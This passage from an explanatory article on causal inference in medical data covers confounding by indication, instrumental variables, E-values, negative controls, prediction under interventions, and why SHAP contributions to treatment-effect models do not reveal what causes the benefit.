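In every row, the second number is −0.10 times the first, so the estimated effect is −10 percentage points. If severity were missing, both expected values would be the same for everyone, and the estimate would be +8 points.

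Dillon and colleagues did this and found no evidence that advertising affected renewals at their simulated company (p = 0.85). The true effect in the simulation was zero, although a high p-value alone would not prove that.

The analyst also has to choose what to adjust for. Dillon and colleagues suggest using the SHAP bar chart to find features that carry similar information, since these may be confounders. But the chart doesn't show whether a feature is a confounder or a consequence of the treatment, and adjusting for a consequence can hide part of the effect. Dillon and colleagues think adjusting is generally safer when in doubt. That is sensible for most variables recorded before treatment but riskier for later ones, as in the hypothetical HIV trial, where adjusting for the CD4 count made a useless drug appear to lower health scores by 8 points.

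### What if an important confounder is missing?

Researchers can sometimes find variation in treatment that is unrelated to how ill patients are. In the earlier hospital example, eager doctors treat 60% of their patients and cautious doctors treat 40%. Counting treated and untreated patients together, 29% of the eager doctors' patients die and 31% of the cautious doctors' do. Treating 20 percentage points more patients therefore goes with a death rate 2 points lower. Dividing −2 by 0.20 gives a treatment effect of −10 points, which is correct even though nobody recorded severity.

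Economists call the type of doctor in this example an instrumental variable. The calculation requires that both types see equally ill patients and differ only in how often they give this treatment. If eager doctors also visited their patients more often, the result could be wrong. Dillon and colleagues mention other designs that use partial randomness, such as comparing people just above and just below a cutoff for treatment.

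When no such variation exists, researchers can at least ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. With the severity marker that is right for 80% of patients, the treatment appeared to add 3.2 points to the risk of death. The table shows what the true effect would be under different assumptions about hidden severity:

| Extra risk from severe illness | Severe illness 20 points more common among treated patients | Severe illness 44 points more common among treated patients |
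|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| 20 points | −0.8 | −5.6 |
| 30 points | −2.8 | −10.0 |

The bottom right figure is correct for the cohort. An analyst who had only the marker would not know that, but would learn that fairly ordinary assumptions reverse the sign. The apparent harm would then be a poor reason to stop the treatment.

A common summary of this idea is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

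E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the observational studies of digoxin, the death rate was 17% higher among users after adjustment. Treating this as a risk ratio of 1.17 gives an E-value of about 1.6. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole increase if it was 1.6 times as common among digoxin users and multiplied the risk of death by 1.6, beyond what the recorded factors accounted for. Unrecorded severity of heart disease could plausibly be that strong.

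Another check is to look for an effect that should not exist. A flu vaccine cannot prevent many deaths in summer, when there is little flu. If vaccinated people still die less often in summer after adjustment, they were probably healthier to begin with. Finding no difference would be reassuring but would not rule out a confounder that matters only in winter.

### Risks with and without treatment

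An average effect is often not enough for a decision about one patient. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend prediction under interventions, which estimates a patient's risk under each treatment option. Developers have to specify which patients face the decision, when they face it, the options, the outcome and how far ahead to predict.

They also recommend choosing the model's predictors separately from the variables used to adjust for confounding. Suppose researchers have the true severity of everyone in the cohort, but doctors who use the finished model will have only the 80% marker. Of the 500 patients with a high marker, 400 are severe. If all 500 received the treatment, their risk would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

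| Marker | Ordinary prediction, treated | Ordinary prediction, untreated | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38.2% | 35.0% | 34% | 44% |
| Low | 25.0% | 21.8% | 16% | 26% |

The doctor enters the same two pieces of information into both models. The ordinary model makes treatment look harmful. The other gives the correct benefit of 10 points because its developers used severity when they built it, which they could not have done if severity had been missing from their data as well.

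Such a model is harder to test than an ordinary one. The ordinary predictions in the table match the recorded deaths, so they would pass the usual checks. The risk under each option is the risk if everyone received that treatment, which the records do not directly show. Checking it requires causal methods and the same assumption that no important confounder is missing.

### Using SHAP to explain a treatment effect

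SHAP can also explain a model whose output is the treatment effect, which is the risk with treatment minus the risk without it. The contributions then show why the estimated effect for one patient differs from the average. Researchers have done this with data from randomised trials, where confounding by indication is not a problem. Explaining a treatment-effect model is much better than ranking the inputs of a mortality model when the aim is to find patients who might benefit more than others.

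The contributions still do not show what causes the benefit. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points in patients with a bacterial infection and does nothing for anyone else. Half of the patients are over 70. Three-quarters of these older patients have a bacterial infection, compared with one-quarter of the younger ones. A trial that records age but not the type of infection would find an effect of −15 points in older patients and −5 in younger ones. SHAP would give age a contribution of −5 points for an older patient and +5 for a younger one, although the drug's effect depends only on the type of infection.

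Those figures correctly describe how the average benefit varies with age. But a 50-year-old with a bacterial infection would benefit by the full 20 points, and an 80-year-old without one would not benefit at all. The trial randomised the drug but not age, so it provides no evidence that age itself makes the drug work.

With observational data, the estimated treatment effect that SHAP explains may already be wrong. Suppose the cohort's treatment lowers risk by 10 points everywhere. Doctors in intensive care give it mostly to severe patients, doctors on the ordinary wards give it at random, and nobody records severity. If both places have the same number and mix of patients, the treatment could appear to raise risk by 8 points in intensive care and lower it by 10 on the wards. SHAP would then give intensive care a contribution of +9 points to the estimated effect, even though the treatment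 works equally well in both places.

Effect models can also be unstable, because no patient's record contains both the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it. Two models trained on the same data may rank patients' traits differently. Averaging the contributions over many models makes the ranking steadier, but it does not correct a bias that all the models share.

Two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment show where this approach could help. SPRINT found that the treatment reduced cardiovascular events in high-risk people without diabetes, while ACCORD found no significant benefit in people with type 2 diabetes. An analyst could explain an effect model for ACCORD's patients using SPRINT's patients as the background. A large contribution from blood glucose would suggest that diabetes might account for the different results. Researchers would have to study glucose lowering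 directly to find out whether it makes the blood pressure treatment work better.
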